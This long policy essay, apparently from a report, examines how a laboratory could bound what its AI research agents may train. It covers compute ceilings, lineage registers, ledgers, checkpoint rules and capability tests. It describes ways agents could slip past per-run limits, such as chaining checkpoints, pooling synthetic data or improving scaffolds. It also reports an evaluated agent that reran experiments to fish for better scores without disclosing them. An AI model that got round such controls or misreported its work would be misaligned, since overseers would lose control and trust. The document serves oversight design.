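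A relative ceiling avoids some of this ageing because it compares a new model with the one it might replace. The best-known example is the EU's one-third rule. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that using one-third of the original training compute is only an indicator of such a change. According to Freshfields, a company that can't know or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

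A third of the example agent's training compute is 10^26 FLOP, and the fine-tune uses about a millionth of that. The gap is deliberate, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high and says that most fine-tuning will fall below it. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold instead of a relative one. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have covered a fine-tuned model once the fine-tuning took 3 × 10^25 operations, or 250,000 times what the agent proposes to use.

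Another weakness of a relative ceiling is that it rises tenfold when a laboratory gives its agents a model trained with ten times the compute, even though nothing has made the larger experiments safer.

Borrowing the EU's idea of a "new model" would be worse still. The European Commission found it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, because developers distil models, merge their weights, or store them with fewer bits. It therefore treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the one-third rule applies only to other companies downstream, not to the original provider. This makes sense for documentation, which should follow a model through all its versions, but a research agent works on behalf of the provider, so a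 ban on training "new models" in this sense would let it retrain its own weights indefinitely.

### Counting earlier training

SB 53 covers the fine-tune despite its very high threshold, because it counts the operations used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. The fine-tuned model therefore starts with the 3 × 10^26 operations used to train the agent's weights and exceeds the threshold before its own training begins.

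Under a cumulative count, the exact ceiling hardly matters, because any ceiling below the compute used to train the agent's model will block every fine-tune of its weights, including a one-minute run that only tests whether the code works. This is a real drawback, though a laboratory can reduce it by having agents test their code on a small model first.

Distillation is harder to catch with a compute ceiling. Suppose the 10-billion-parameter student had already been trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Distillation adds almost nothing to that. If the class also counts the generation of synthetic data, as the Commission does, the total rises by less than 1% and remains under 10^24. The student exceeds the ceiling only if the count also includes the teacher's own training. SB 53 doesn't appear to require this, because the developer has not modified the teacher. Counting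 it everywhere would be unworkable anyway, because ordinary web text now contains so much writing by language models that nearly every new model's total would include some frontier model's compute.

The draft agreement sets a separate, lower ceiling for existing models of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, meaning any training after the initial large run. Scher and colleagues explain that 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP already existed by mid-2025, many with openly released weights. Nobody can recall those weights, but a treaty can still prohibit large modifications to them. The fine-tune in the example would need to be more than 800 times bigger to reach this ceiling. The draft applies the ceiling to each run, which raises the question of what many small runs can add up to.

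California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they determine that a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new disclosure, but it lets them choose the criteria. They will therefore have to define part of what counts as a successor, whatever they decide about research agents. They must also describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so the law covers even a successor that is never released.

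### Lineage

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a wording of the 2024 red line against self-improvement that also forbids AI systems from copying themselves without human approval. The closest rule to this ban on copying that a computer can check is one about lineage, the record of which earlier weights, data and model outputs went into a model. A simple version forbids any run from training the agent's own weights or those of any model descended from them.

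To apply the ban, the laboratory gives every saved set of weights an identifier and registers its parents, meaning the model the run started from or all the models it merged. Before each launch, the training service checks the proposed starting weights and all their ancestors in the register. If it finds the agent's model, it refuses the run and sends the proposal to a person. This check doesn't require estimating a model's ability. The storage system can also enforce the ban by withholding the weights, which doesn't require the agent's cooperation.

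The simple version misses strong weights from outside the agent's own family. The company may have another frontier model with a separate history, or the agent may download one that a competitor has released. A laboratory can close this gap by listing the weights a run may start from, rather than those it may not. The small model trained from scratch is still allowed because it doesn't start from existing weights, but an unfamiliar download is barred until someone has reviewed it.

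The definition of descent must be wider to cover distillation. The register can record parents for datasets as well as models, so that a model trained on the agent's solutions counts as the agent's descendant. The laboratory's own services generate those solutions and can label them at the source, so the rule need not extend to chatbot text picked up from the web. The rule would still affect a lot of ordinary research, including experiments like those in RSIGym, where agents could query frontier models.

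A difficult case is a strong model that only grades another model's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student may write all the text itself, but the strong model's scores still carry some of its judgement. A rule that covers only text would miss this, and one that also covers scores would stop many harmless experiments in which a strong model marks a small one's arithmetic. A list of approved teacher models for each experiment class seems more practical, with weaker models on the list for routine grading.

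A lineage rule also doesn't limit model size. A very large model trained from scratch on ordinary text has no forbidden ancestors, so the rule works only alongside a compute cap.

### Capability and intended use

The most direct definition would forbid training any model as capable as the agent. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer limits like this, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before it exists. They base their limits on compute instead because that measure is available.

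EU law combines a compute threshold with a capability standard. Under the AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also allow exceptions to their 10^23 FLOP threshold in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify as general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually capable model below 10^23 can. A laboratory could likewise use compute and lineage to decide which training runs may start, and a capability test to decide what may be done with the resulting model. Whether any test is good enough for the second decision is a separate question.

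Defining the ban by intended use would match people's worry that an agent will set out to build its replacement, but such a criterion can easily exempt everything the ban is meant to cover. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, for example, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Every experiment in a pre-approved class would fall under that exclusion.

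The draft agreement avoids disputes about motives by requiring the parties to assume that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. A laboratory could similarly presume that any run starting from protected weights is successor training, regardless of the purpose stated in the agent's plan.

A model's use after training is easier to control than the training itself. Bodkin and colleagues mention a 2026 proposal by Lifland and others that combines compute caps on capabilities research with a compulsory delay before a new model may do AI research. The laboratory can enforce the delay because it controls which weights its research agents run on. The delay would give people time to examine the successor before it started designing the next model, though it would not prevent the successor from being trained.

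### Gains outside the weights

No definition of training covers the new scaffold, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The draft agreement defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, which is about as broad as such a definition can be. It also restricts research into methods for creating frontier models, but explicitly exempts methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting.

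Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this omission is becoming more serious. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and some are at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They criticise what they call model-level governance, which includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and adding safeguards to it. This approach assumes that a model's abilities depend mainly on the compute and data used in training. They describe three ways ability can grow without a better base model.

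Inference gain comes from spending more compute when the model answers, for example by letting it reason for longer or compare many attempts. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, when it repeatedly combined its own attempts. Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds and narrow fine-tuning. Their example is Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Asset gain comes from restricted resources that the model's developer didn't have when testing it, such as classified data. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute.

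If gains of that size were common, a training threshold would be a poor measure of ability. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26, though only on the tasks that the dataset covered. Nearly every threshold in the table of existing texts falls between those two figures. But this is a position paper with no new experiments, and its examples are successes that other teams chose to publish, so they don't show how large a typical gain is.

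Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that base models still limit what a scaffold can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations did use models at or near the frontier. They reply that weaker models are becoming good enough for more people to do dangerous things with them, and that they want to supplement model-level rules, not abolish them. The objection has a different consequence for a research agent, which already runs on a frontier model. Goemans and colleagues think complex scaffolds may bring larger gains when the base model is better. An agent that improves its own scaffold is therefore working where such gains are likely to be largest. The harness rewrite in RSIGym is a small example of an agent doing this.

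Goemans and colleagues, who have regulators in mind, worry mainly that outsiders will build systems that the developer never tested. A laboratory is better placed than those regulators because it chooses the scaffold its own agents use. It can therefore define the agent as the whole system: weights, scaffold, tools and the compute allowed for each answer. The agent may experiment with new scaffolds on a separate copy, but only a person can put a new one into service. To enforce this, the laboratory keeps the working scaffold in a code repository that the agent can read but not change.

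With that addition, a ban could read as follows. No run may start from weights outside an approved list, or train on text or scores produced by a model outside a second list. No agent may change the system it runs on. Any model that performs as well as the agent on an agreed test must go to a person for review before anyone uses it.

This wording depends on a clear difference between training a model and using it. Goemans and colleagues expect that continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing as it works, could remove that difference. Current language models are largely static, partly because learning new tasks tends to damage old skills. If developers solve that problem, an agent will modify its own weights during ordinary work, and the lineage rule would forbid it to work at all.

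### Does a more precise line protect less?

Some researchers doubt that any wording of this kind can work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. One topic was red lines, defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. The interviewees were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw difficulties.

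The main objection, as a forecasting researcher put it, was that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of runaway self-improvement. A phrase such as "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but gives an inspector nothing to measure. An inspector can measure a benchmark score, but a harmless model may reach it and a dangerous one may not. Others thought that verification would be extremely hard, or that any threshold fixed now would look silly in hindsight. Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as compulsory reporting on how far companies have automated their research.

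The interviews are better evidence of the arguments than of how many researchers hold them. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part, and the sample was not random. One author developed the themes alone, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The counts also depend on the definition used. According to the abstract, 20 of the 25 participants named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, while Bodkin and colleagues cite one of the charts as showing that 14 ranked it as a serious or primary risk.

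The forecaster's point fits the four experiments quite well. A ban on models that "could replace the agent" addresses the right concern, but nobody can check it at launch. A ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP is easy to check but allows all four. The lineage rule is just as concrete as the FLOP ceiling, yet it blocks the fine-tune. Some of the drift the forecaster describes therefore comes from a poor choice of variable, and a better one can reduce it.

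Defenders of imperfect lines reply that people can at least see whether someone has crossed them. One participant, formerly at a frontier company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The European Commission similarly calls training compute an imperfect proxy, but one that providers can estimate fairly easily before a run. Scher and colleagues add that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and point to the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Their draft allows no more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. A cluster of that size would need two years at peak speed to perform 10^24 FLOP, so counting chips also gives inspectors a reasonable check on training.

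This reply is strong for a treaty between governments that distrust each other, because a vague limit would be nearly worthless to them. Inside a laboratory it is weaker in one way and stronger in another. When an experiment falls outside a pre-approved class, a person spends perhaps half an hour reading the proposal, and no sanctions follow. The laboratory can therefore set the limit well short of the danger and accept many false alarms, which answers much of the worry that a crude limit will block useful work.

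Missed cases are the larger problem. Research agents run thousands of experiments in search of improvements, and they will find more where the limits are loosest, even if no agent intends to evade the limits. If the class restricts training and leaves scaffolds free, progress will come from scaffolds. OpenAI saw something similar among its own staff when it restricted work on Astra and most of the freed processors went to other models. The limits are therefore likely to miss more of the risk as agents work within the class, and perfect compliance would not reveal this.

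A laboratory can look for that gap directly by combining the strongest model and the best scaffold that have come out of the class every few months and comparing the result with the agent. California will do a slower version of this for SB 53. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model, considering whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. A class that agents use every night needs the comparison more than once a year.

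## Can many permitted experiments add up to a forbidden result?

Most of the limits so far apply to one run at a time. However, runs that each obey the limits could together produce something nobody would have approved as a single experiment.

Permitted experiments can add up to a forbidden result in three ways. An agent can continue one training job through many short runs. Several agents can pass data, weights or code to each other, so that one run benefits from the computation done in many others. Or small experiments can reveal a better training method, which somebody later uses in a large run.

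### Thirty thousand runs a day

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, also reports Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents at work at once. Suppose each of them trained one small model a day like the one in the earlier examples, which takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The daily total would be:

30,000 × 1.2 × 10^20 = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which the agents would match in less than six days. They would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP for a single run in under seven hours. The scenario is deliberately extreme, since it would require about 104,000 H100 chips running around the clock at 40% utilisation, and many of Anthropic's agents presumably write code or read logs rather than train models.

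Even so, six days of this would produce about 180,000 weak models rather than GPT-4. Each model starts from random weights and has to learn grammar and arithmetic without anything the earlier models learned. Averaging their weights would not help, because models that start from different random weights store similar knowledge in different places. A majority vote among them would remove some errors, but it could not supply a skill that they all lack. In a single large run, each step improves on the weights from the previous step. The sum of many runs therefore matters only if weights, data or ideas carry over between them.

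### Continuing one job

Weights carry over most directly through a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a partly trained model. When a job reaches its limit of 200 GPU-hours, the scheduler stops it. The agent can then launch another run from the last checkpoint, and the scheduler counts that run's GPU-hours from zero. The agent may do this without trying to evade the limit, since engineers routinely restart jobs that run out of time. One reason for having a pre-approved class was to let the agent restart such jobs at night without waking anybody.

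Reaching GPT-4's compute would take about 167,000 of the small runs, one after another. On eight GPUs, each run lasts just over ten hours, so the chain would take about 200 years. On 1,000 GPUs, each run lasts five minutes and the chain takes 19 months, and on 10,000 GPUs it takes two months, ignoring the time lost at each restart. All three versions use the same number of GPU-hours, so a class should also cap how many GPUs a run may use at once. This also limits model size, because ordinary training needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and eight H100s can hold only about 40 billion parameters.

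Agents could get around the slowness by working in parallel. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, warns that progress in distributed training could undermine limits on compute, and mentions DiLoCo, a method in which separate groups of processors train copies of the same model for a while, combine their changes, and start again from the combined version. The copies can be merged because they share a starting point. Each copy's training between merges could look like an unrelated short run to a scheduler. A hundred copies would cut the 200 years to two if they lost no efficiency, though in practice they would lose some.

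### Pooling work between agents

Agents can also combine their computation by sharing data. Suppose 500 agents each spend 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP having an approved 10-billion-parameter model write solutions to programming problems. Each agent generates 6 billion tokens and puts the best 1% in a shared folder, which then holds 30 billion tokens. Another agent trains a 1-billion-parameter model on the folder, using 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. The training run is within the class limit, but producing its data took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, over 300 times as much.

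The resulting model will still be weaker than its teacher at most things, but it could do surprisingly well on programming problems for its size, because it has learned only from the teacher's best attempts. Counting synthetic data towards a run's budget would not catch this, because the data has already been counted towards the budgets of other runs.

A reviewer who read any one of the 501 transcripts would see nothing wrong. According to Mint, Anthropic says its monitoring is designed to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents as well as immediate threats. The published counts of flagged transcripts do not show how well the monitoring does this.

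### A ledger that follows the work

One remedy is a shared ledger that records each run's compute, its project, and the models and datasets it used. The ledger extends the lineage register from the ban on successor-scale models by adding a compute figure for each ancestor. In this small example, every run uses 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

| Run | Starting weights | Training data | Lineage total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
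| A | random | web text | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| B | A | web text | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| C | A | web text | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| D | B and C, merged | web text | 4.8 × 10^20 |
| E | random | solutions written by D | 6.0 × 10^20 |

The lineage total is the run's own compute plus that of every distinct ancestor. Run A is an ancestor of D by two routes, but it counts only once. The example leaves out the compute used to write the solutions. If the class caps the lineage total at 5 × 10^20 FLOP, the scheduler rejects run E, even though E starts from random weights and is no larger than A.

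To calculate this, the ledger needs a reliable identifier for every run, checkpoint and dataset. The training and storage services should write the entries, since an agent that keeps its own records can leave things out. The laboratory should also assign the project labels, because agents could otherwise split one project across several labels.

The ledger fails when agents share something useful outside a registered file. An agent can paste a hundred worked examples into a message, or copy a learning rate that took 300 runs to find. Code is especially hard to account for. If every run that used a faster training script inherited all the compute spent discovering it, every run in the laboratory would soon exceed its lineage cap, but if none of that compute were counted, the ledger would miss some of the most valuable things that agents share.

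### A total for the whole class

A simpler remedy is to cap the total compute that all runs in a class may use in a given period. Barnett discusses this kind of cap for companies and researchers, with an example of 10^21 FLOP a month. The budget could reset on a fixed date, or only after an audit confirms that nobody used it for anything prohibited. The scheduler needs only the size and class of each run, so this cap is much easier to enforce than a lineage cap.

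A cumulative budget cannot distinguish 30,000 unrelated runs from one job split into 30,000 parts. Barnett's example budget would cover eight of the small runs, too few to be useful to a large group of agents. A budget big enough for 30,000 agents would also allow a long chain of runs. A laboratory with several classes also needs a total budget across all of them, or agents will move work from a class that has used up its budget to one that has not.

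A class total is more useful for keeping agents from getting too far ahead of their reviewers. If reviewers can properly examine a week's runs in a week, the total can cover a week's runs and reset only when the review is finished. A bad limit then does at most a week's damage before someone has a chance to notice.

### Which checkpoints may be reused

A rule about which checkpoints a run may start from would deal with chains more directly. A new run could start only from random weights or from a model on the approved list. A run could also resume from its own checkpoint after a crash or time limit, but all its parts would share one compute cap. Agents could test any other checkpoint made inside the class, but could not train it further until a person had added it to the list.

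To enforce this, the storage service must record which run made each checkpoint and identify which run requests to read it. Giving testing jobs read access is risky if they can copy the weights elsewhere, so they should query the model through a service without getting access to the file.

The rule blocks run B in the table, but not a run like E, which learns from a model's output. It also hinders legitimate work, because reinforcement learning often proceeds in stages and a researcher may want to try ten endings from the same halfway point. If a person has to approve every halfway point, much of the saving in review time disappears. The laboratory could keep that saving by letting software approve any checkpoint that passes a few tests, but runs could then be chained together again.

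### Can small runs find methods that matter at scale?

None of these remedies prevents agents from discovering a better training method and writing it down. How much this matters depends on whether agents can use low-compute experiments to find methods that work in large models.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations that developers used to pre-train two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments. The table compares some of his estimates with the small run of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

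| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the paper's experiments | Share of one small run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 8% |
| AdamW | adjusts the weights during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 15% |
| Transformer | basic design of current language models | 4.0 × 10^19 | 33% |
| RMSNorm | keeps numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 114% |
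| FlashAttention | speeds up a central calculation | 6.2 × 10^20 | 518% |

An agent may therefore start, without asking, a single run with enough compute to repeat the published experiments behind the transformer three times. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no arithmetic because they were faster ways of calculating the same result, though some required many processors to test. Barnett estimates that half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, or under a cap of eight H100s.

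These figures leave out failed experiments, earlier research that the innovation built on, and many of the later tests at large scale. Barnett also found that the compute used for innovations was growing about 2.5 times a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and caps would then be much more restrictive. He also points out that researchers short of compute would use it more carefully. Agents working under a cap already have some reason to do so.

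The amount of compute used in early experiments on an innovation does not predict how much it will help a large model. Researchers often express the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of ten means that the new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute. Some gains are the same at every scale, while others grow as compute increases. Suppose a method gives a twofold gain at 10^20 FLOP, and the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^25 FLOP the gain is 2 × 2^5 = 64.

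Ho and colleagues, who produced the earlier estimate of an eight-month halving time, found little sign of such growth in their data. Gundlach and colleagues disagree. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage was about eightfold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they attribute 88% of the total gain (on a logarithmic scale) to this change of design and to a better balance between model size and data. The exact share is uncertain because the extrapolation magnifies small errors in the measured slope.

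They conclude that an important method may look modest in small experiments, or even make a small model worse. This suggests that a class of small runs will miss some of the most powerful discoveries. Yet their own tiny experiments still revealed that the transformer's advantage grows with model size. They knew which method to test, but even if large runs are forbidden, an agent could test all its ideas at four or five small sizes and pick out those whose advantage increases.

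The combined gain from several small improvements can be smaller than the product of their separate gains, because some improvements partly fix the same problem. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold, although the separate results multiplied to 21.7-fold. A laboratory that wants to know how much its agents have achieved should therefore test their discoveries together.

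In at least one clear case, a method moved from very small runs to a very large one. Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest mentioned earlier, helped establish an optimiser called Muon, which determines how the weights change at each step. Moonshot AI later used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. The original became unstable at that size, so the transfer took further work with large models.

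A laboratory can still intervene before methods from small experiments are used in a large training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. In reality, the dependence on compute is weaker, but a method whose benefit grows with scale provides most of that benefit in runs far larger than any pre-approved class allows. If a person must approve every large run, the proposal for each run should list the methods that came from agents and the evidence for each method.

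### What agents have managed so far

Cheap experiments may be enough for a skilled researcher to make a discovery, but agents also need good ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can make a discovery comparable to one by human researchers. The human discovery used for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

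Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing method, with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Its technique also slowed training. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%.

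Under a limit of 200 GPU-hours per run, each agent's allowance would have covered 15 full-length runs. The agents used some of it to repeat almost identical training and pick the best result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. Permitted runs can also add up to a false result in this way. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 runs of a useless method will look almost two standard deviations better than average. A ledger sorted by project would reveal the 19 other attempts.

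InnovationEval compares agents with only one human technique, so the 15% is weak evidence about other kinds of research. But agents also do poorly at inventing methods in broader tests. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, each restricted to one component of a system. An agent's improvement had to work in at least three settings, and a cap on model size stopped it from winning by building a bigger model. The agents were better at tuning than at inventing methods, and were far from reliably beating human designs. More search or compute did not solve the problem, which is some evidence against the idea that enough small runs will eventually find anything.

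Contributors to the speedrun made training 33 times as fast through 82 recorded steps, an average of just over 4% per step, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, let six models work from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 sped it up by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. These gains are small, but the speedrun's history shows how much small gains can add up when people keep the changes that work. Across public projects, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds no dramatic acceleration in the discovery of optimisations, although laboratories may be making discoveries they do not publish.

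*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a much stronger result on a narrower task. Models received a fixed research problem and designed a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Each attempt could use 40 H100-hours, a fifth of the hypothetical class limit. Claude Opus 5.5 exceeded the best human expert's result, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much experimental compute to reach the same score.

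The two results do not conflict, because TasteVal does not require the model to choose a problem, and its best model is newer than the two in InnovationEval. Together they suggest that agents get the most done within a class when a person supplies the question. A laboratory that bases its class total on how much human researchers get done per GPU-hour will set it too high for work where a person supplies the question.

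### Limits based on time to danger

The remedies above limit what goes into research. A laboratory could instead estimate how long a skilled team would need to get from what the class permits to something dangerous. This is often called breakout time. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the idea, aiming to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

A September 2026 proposal for an AI pause would keep permitted systems at least two to three years away from full self-improvement or the ability to carry out biological attacks. The margin is wide because the estimate could easily be wrong, and the real time might be only one year. If somebody discovered or leaked a more efficient method, the authority in charge would tighten the limits.

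A simple model shows why this suits the problem of many small runs. Call the actual compute multiplied by efficiency gains "effective compute". If a dangerous model needs G times the effective compute of the best permitted one, and a team can increase its effective compute by a factor of r each year, then:

years to danger = log G ÷ log r

With G = 100 and r = 3, the time is 4.2 years. If agents in the class find a set of methods that together give a tenfold gain, G falls to 10 and the time falls to 2.1 years. If agents also speed up research so that r rises to 9, the time falls to just over one year. Three quarters of the margin is then gone, but a per-run cap would not detect the loss because no run has broken a limit.

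Nobody can measure G or r with much confidence. In Sherburn's data, the compute multiplier of frontier models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, but their final scores double only every 14.6 months. Both measure skill at designing experiments, so neither is a direct estimate of r. If estimates of r varied as widely, a tenfold gap would take anywhere from ten months to four years to close.

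OpenAI has proposed a common measure that might help with G. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the company wants developers to compare models by how well they predict text after pre-training. This would capture efficiency gains that a FLOP count misses, but it would miss a lot of other progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on it despite being almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later training and longer reasoning.

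Time to danger therefore doesn't work as a limit on individual runs, because a scheduler cannot calculate it before a launch. It can still help people choose the limits that a scheduler does enforce. Inspectors in Iran counted centrifuges and weighed uranium rather than measuring breakout time, but negotiators had chosen the permitted amounts with a one-year breakout time as the goal. A laboratory could set its class total and lineage cap in the same way, using the shortest plausible estimate of time to danger. It could also check that estimate by giving a few of its best researchers everything the class has produced and two weeks to build the most capable system they can.

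## Can a capability test mark the edge of a class?

The limits described so far restrict the compute, data and weights that go into experiments. A laboratory could also limit the capabilities of the AI systems involved. To do this, it needs a capability evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do, scored against a stated threshold.

A class can contain two capability thresholds. An agent threshold determines which research agents may start runs under the class, so the laboratory checks it before any launch. A model threshold applies to the model being trained, and the run must stop if that model's score passes it. The agent threshold is easier to apply because the agent already exists and people can take weeks to examine it, while a model in training changes by the hour.

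### Which agents may use the class?

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes two versions of an agent threshold. The group, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, drafted them in about a week as ideas for American regulation and calls them tentative. Its preferred version would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research or assist with it. The alternative would allow only models that score below a set level on a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

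Software can check a date instantly. The service that issues an agent its key looks up the model in a register, finds the day its training finished, and refuses the key if fewer than nine months have passed since then. Nobody has to design a test, and a model cannot gain access by performing badly on one.

The date still needs a definition, because developers keep training a model after its release to fix faults and add skills. If every update resets the date, a laboratory that repairs a safeguard in its research agent loses use of the agent for nine months. If updates don't count, the laboratory can keep adding skills to an old model. It could let a model keep its old date after a safety fix if the model's score on a research test does not rise, but it would then still need the test. The date also doesn't reflect gains from a new scaffold or more compute per answer.

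A limit set by date also moves with the frontier. Suppose the length of task that new models can complete doubles every four months. A rule that keeps research agents nine months behind the newest models then limits them to tasks about a fifth as long as those models can complete. A year later, the same rule permits agents that can complete tasks eight times as long as before.

A fixed score would not drift in this way, and it is more closely tied to the risk, because a model that can sabotage an experiment does not become safer as it ages. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could hold such a cap constant on its own only if the cap were fairly high, presumably because other countries would otherwise overtake the United States. A single laboratory with competitors has the same problem.

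The score must also measure the right ability, since a general index might rise because a model has learned more chemistry. The AI Futures Project suggests concentrating on risky skills such as automating AI research, but Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, not the choice of research ideas. They add that it is unclear how far better scores translate into faster work. They suggest randomised trials that compare people with AI systems, which take much more effort.

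The date rule also suits people who disagree about how fast AI will improve. It barely slows research if progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one, and it slows research most if progress is fast, when the danger is greatest. The rule also postpones the point at which agents become capable of sabotaging research or training the next model to serve their own aims. The public would get each model before its developer used it for research, so people outside the company would have time to find its faults.

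Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a shorter delay. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists speed limits among five principles for American legislation. According to the details quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), anyone would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. This rule also depends on a capability test, since somebody has to decide whether the new model is significantly more capable. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

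Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, used the group's forecasting model to estimate the effect of these delays. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The later milestone is delayed more, probably because several generations of models have each had to wait by then.

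Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates the effect at only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. All these estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and they come from a group that would prefer a complete pause. Still, keeping a new model out of research seems to slow progress more than delaying one training run while research continues.

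These proposals would bar a new model from AI research altogether. A laboratory with pre-approved classes can adopt a milder rule that lets its newest model propose experiments but requires sign-off for each run, while a model with nine months of logs may start runs without it. A company can adopt this rule on its own, whereas an agreement between competitors to slow down could break American antitrust law, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

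Either version needs a way to detect when an agent gets help from another model. A scheduler records which agent submitted a job, but not whether that agent asked a newer model for advice first. The API gateway must therefore apply the same date or score limit to every model the agent can consult. The AI Futures Project would ideally let newer models do testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop these exceptions if companies used them as loopholes.

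### Stopping a run partway

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, already includes testing during development. Developers of the most capable models must describe the "trigger points" at which they will run extra evaluations. They may define these points by time, training compute or stage of development, or by changes in who can use the model and what it can do with its tools. The extra evaluations may be lighter than a full assessment and may, for example, consist of a set of automated tests.

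Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to unchecked progress. According to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*, his checkpoints depend on a model's abilities. For example, once a model can escape or bypass ordinary containment, it needs certification before the next step. A pre-approved class requires both a schedule for testing and a result that stops the run.

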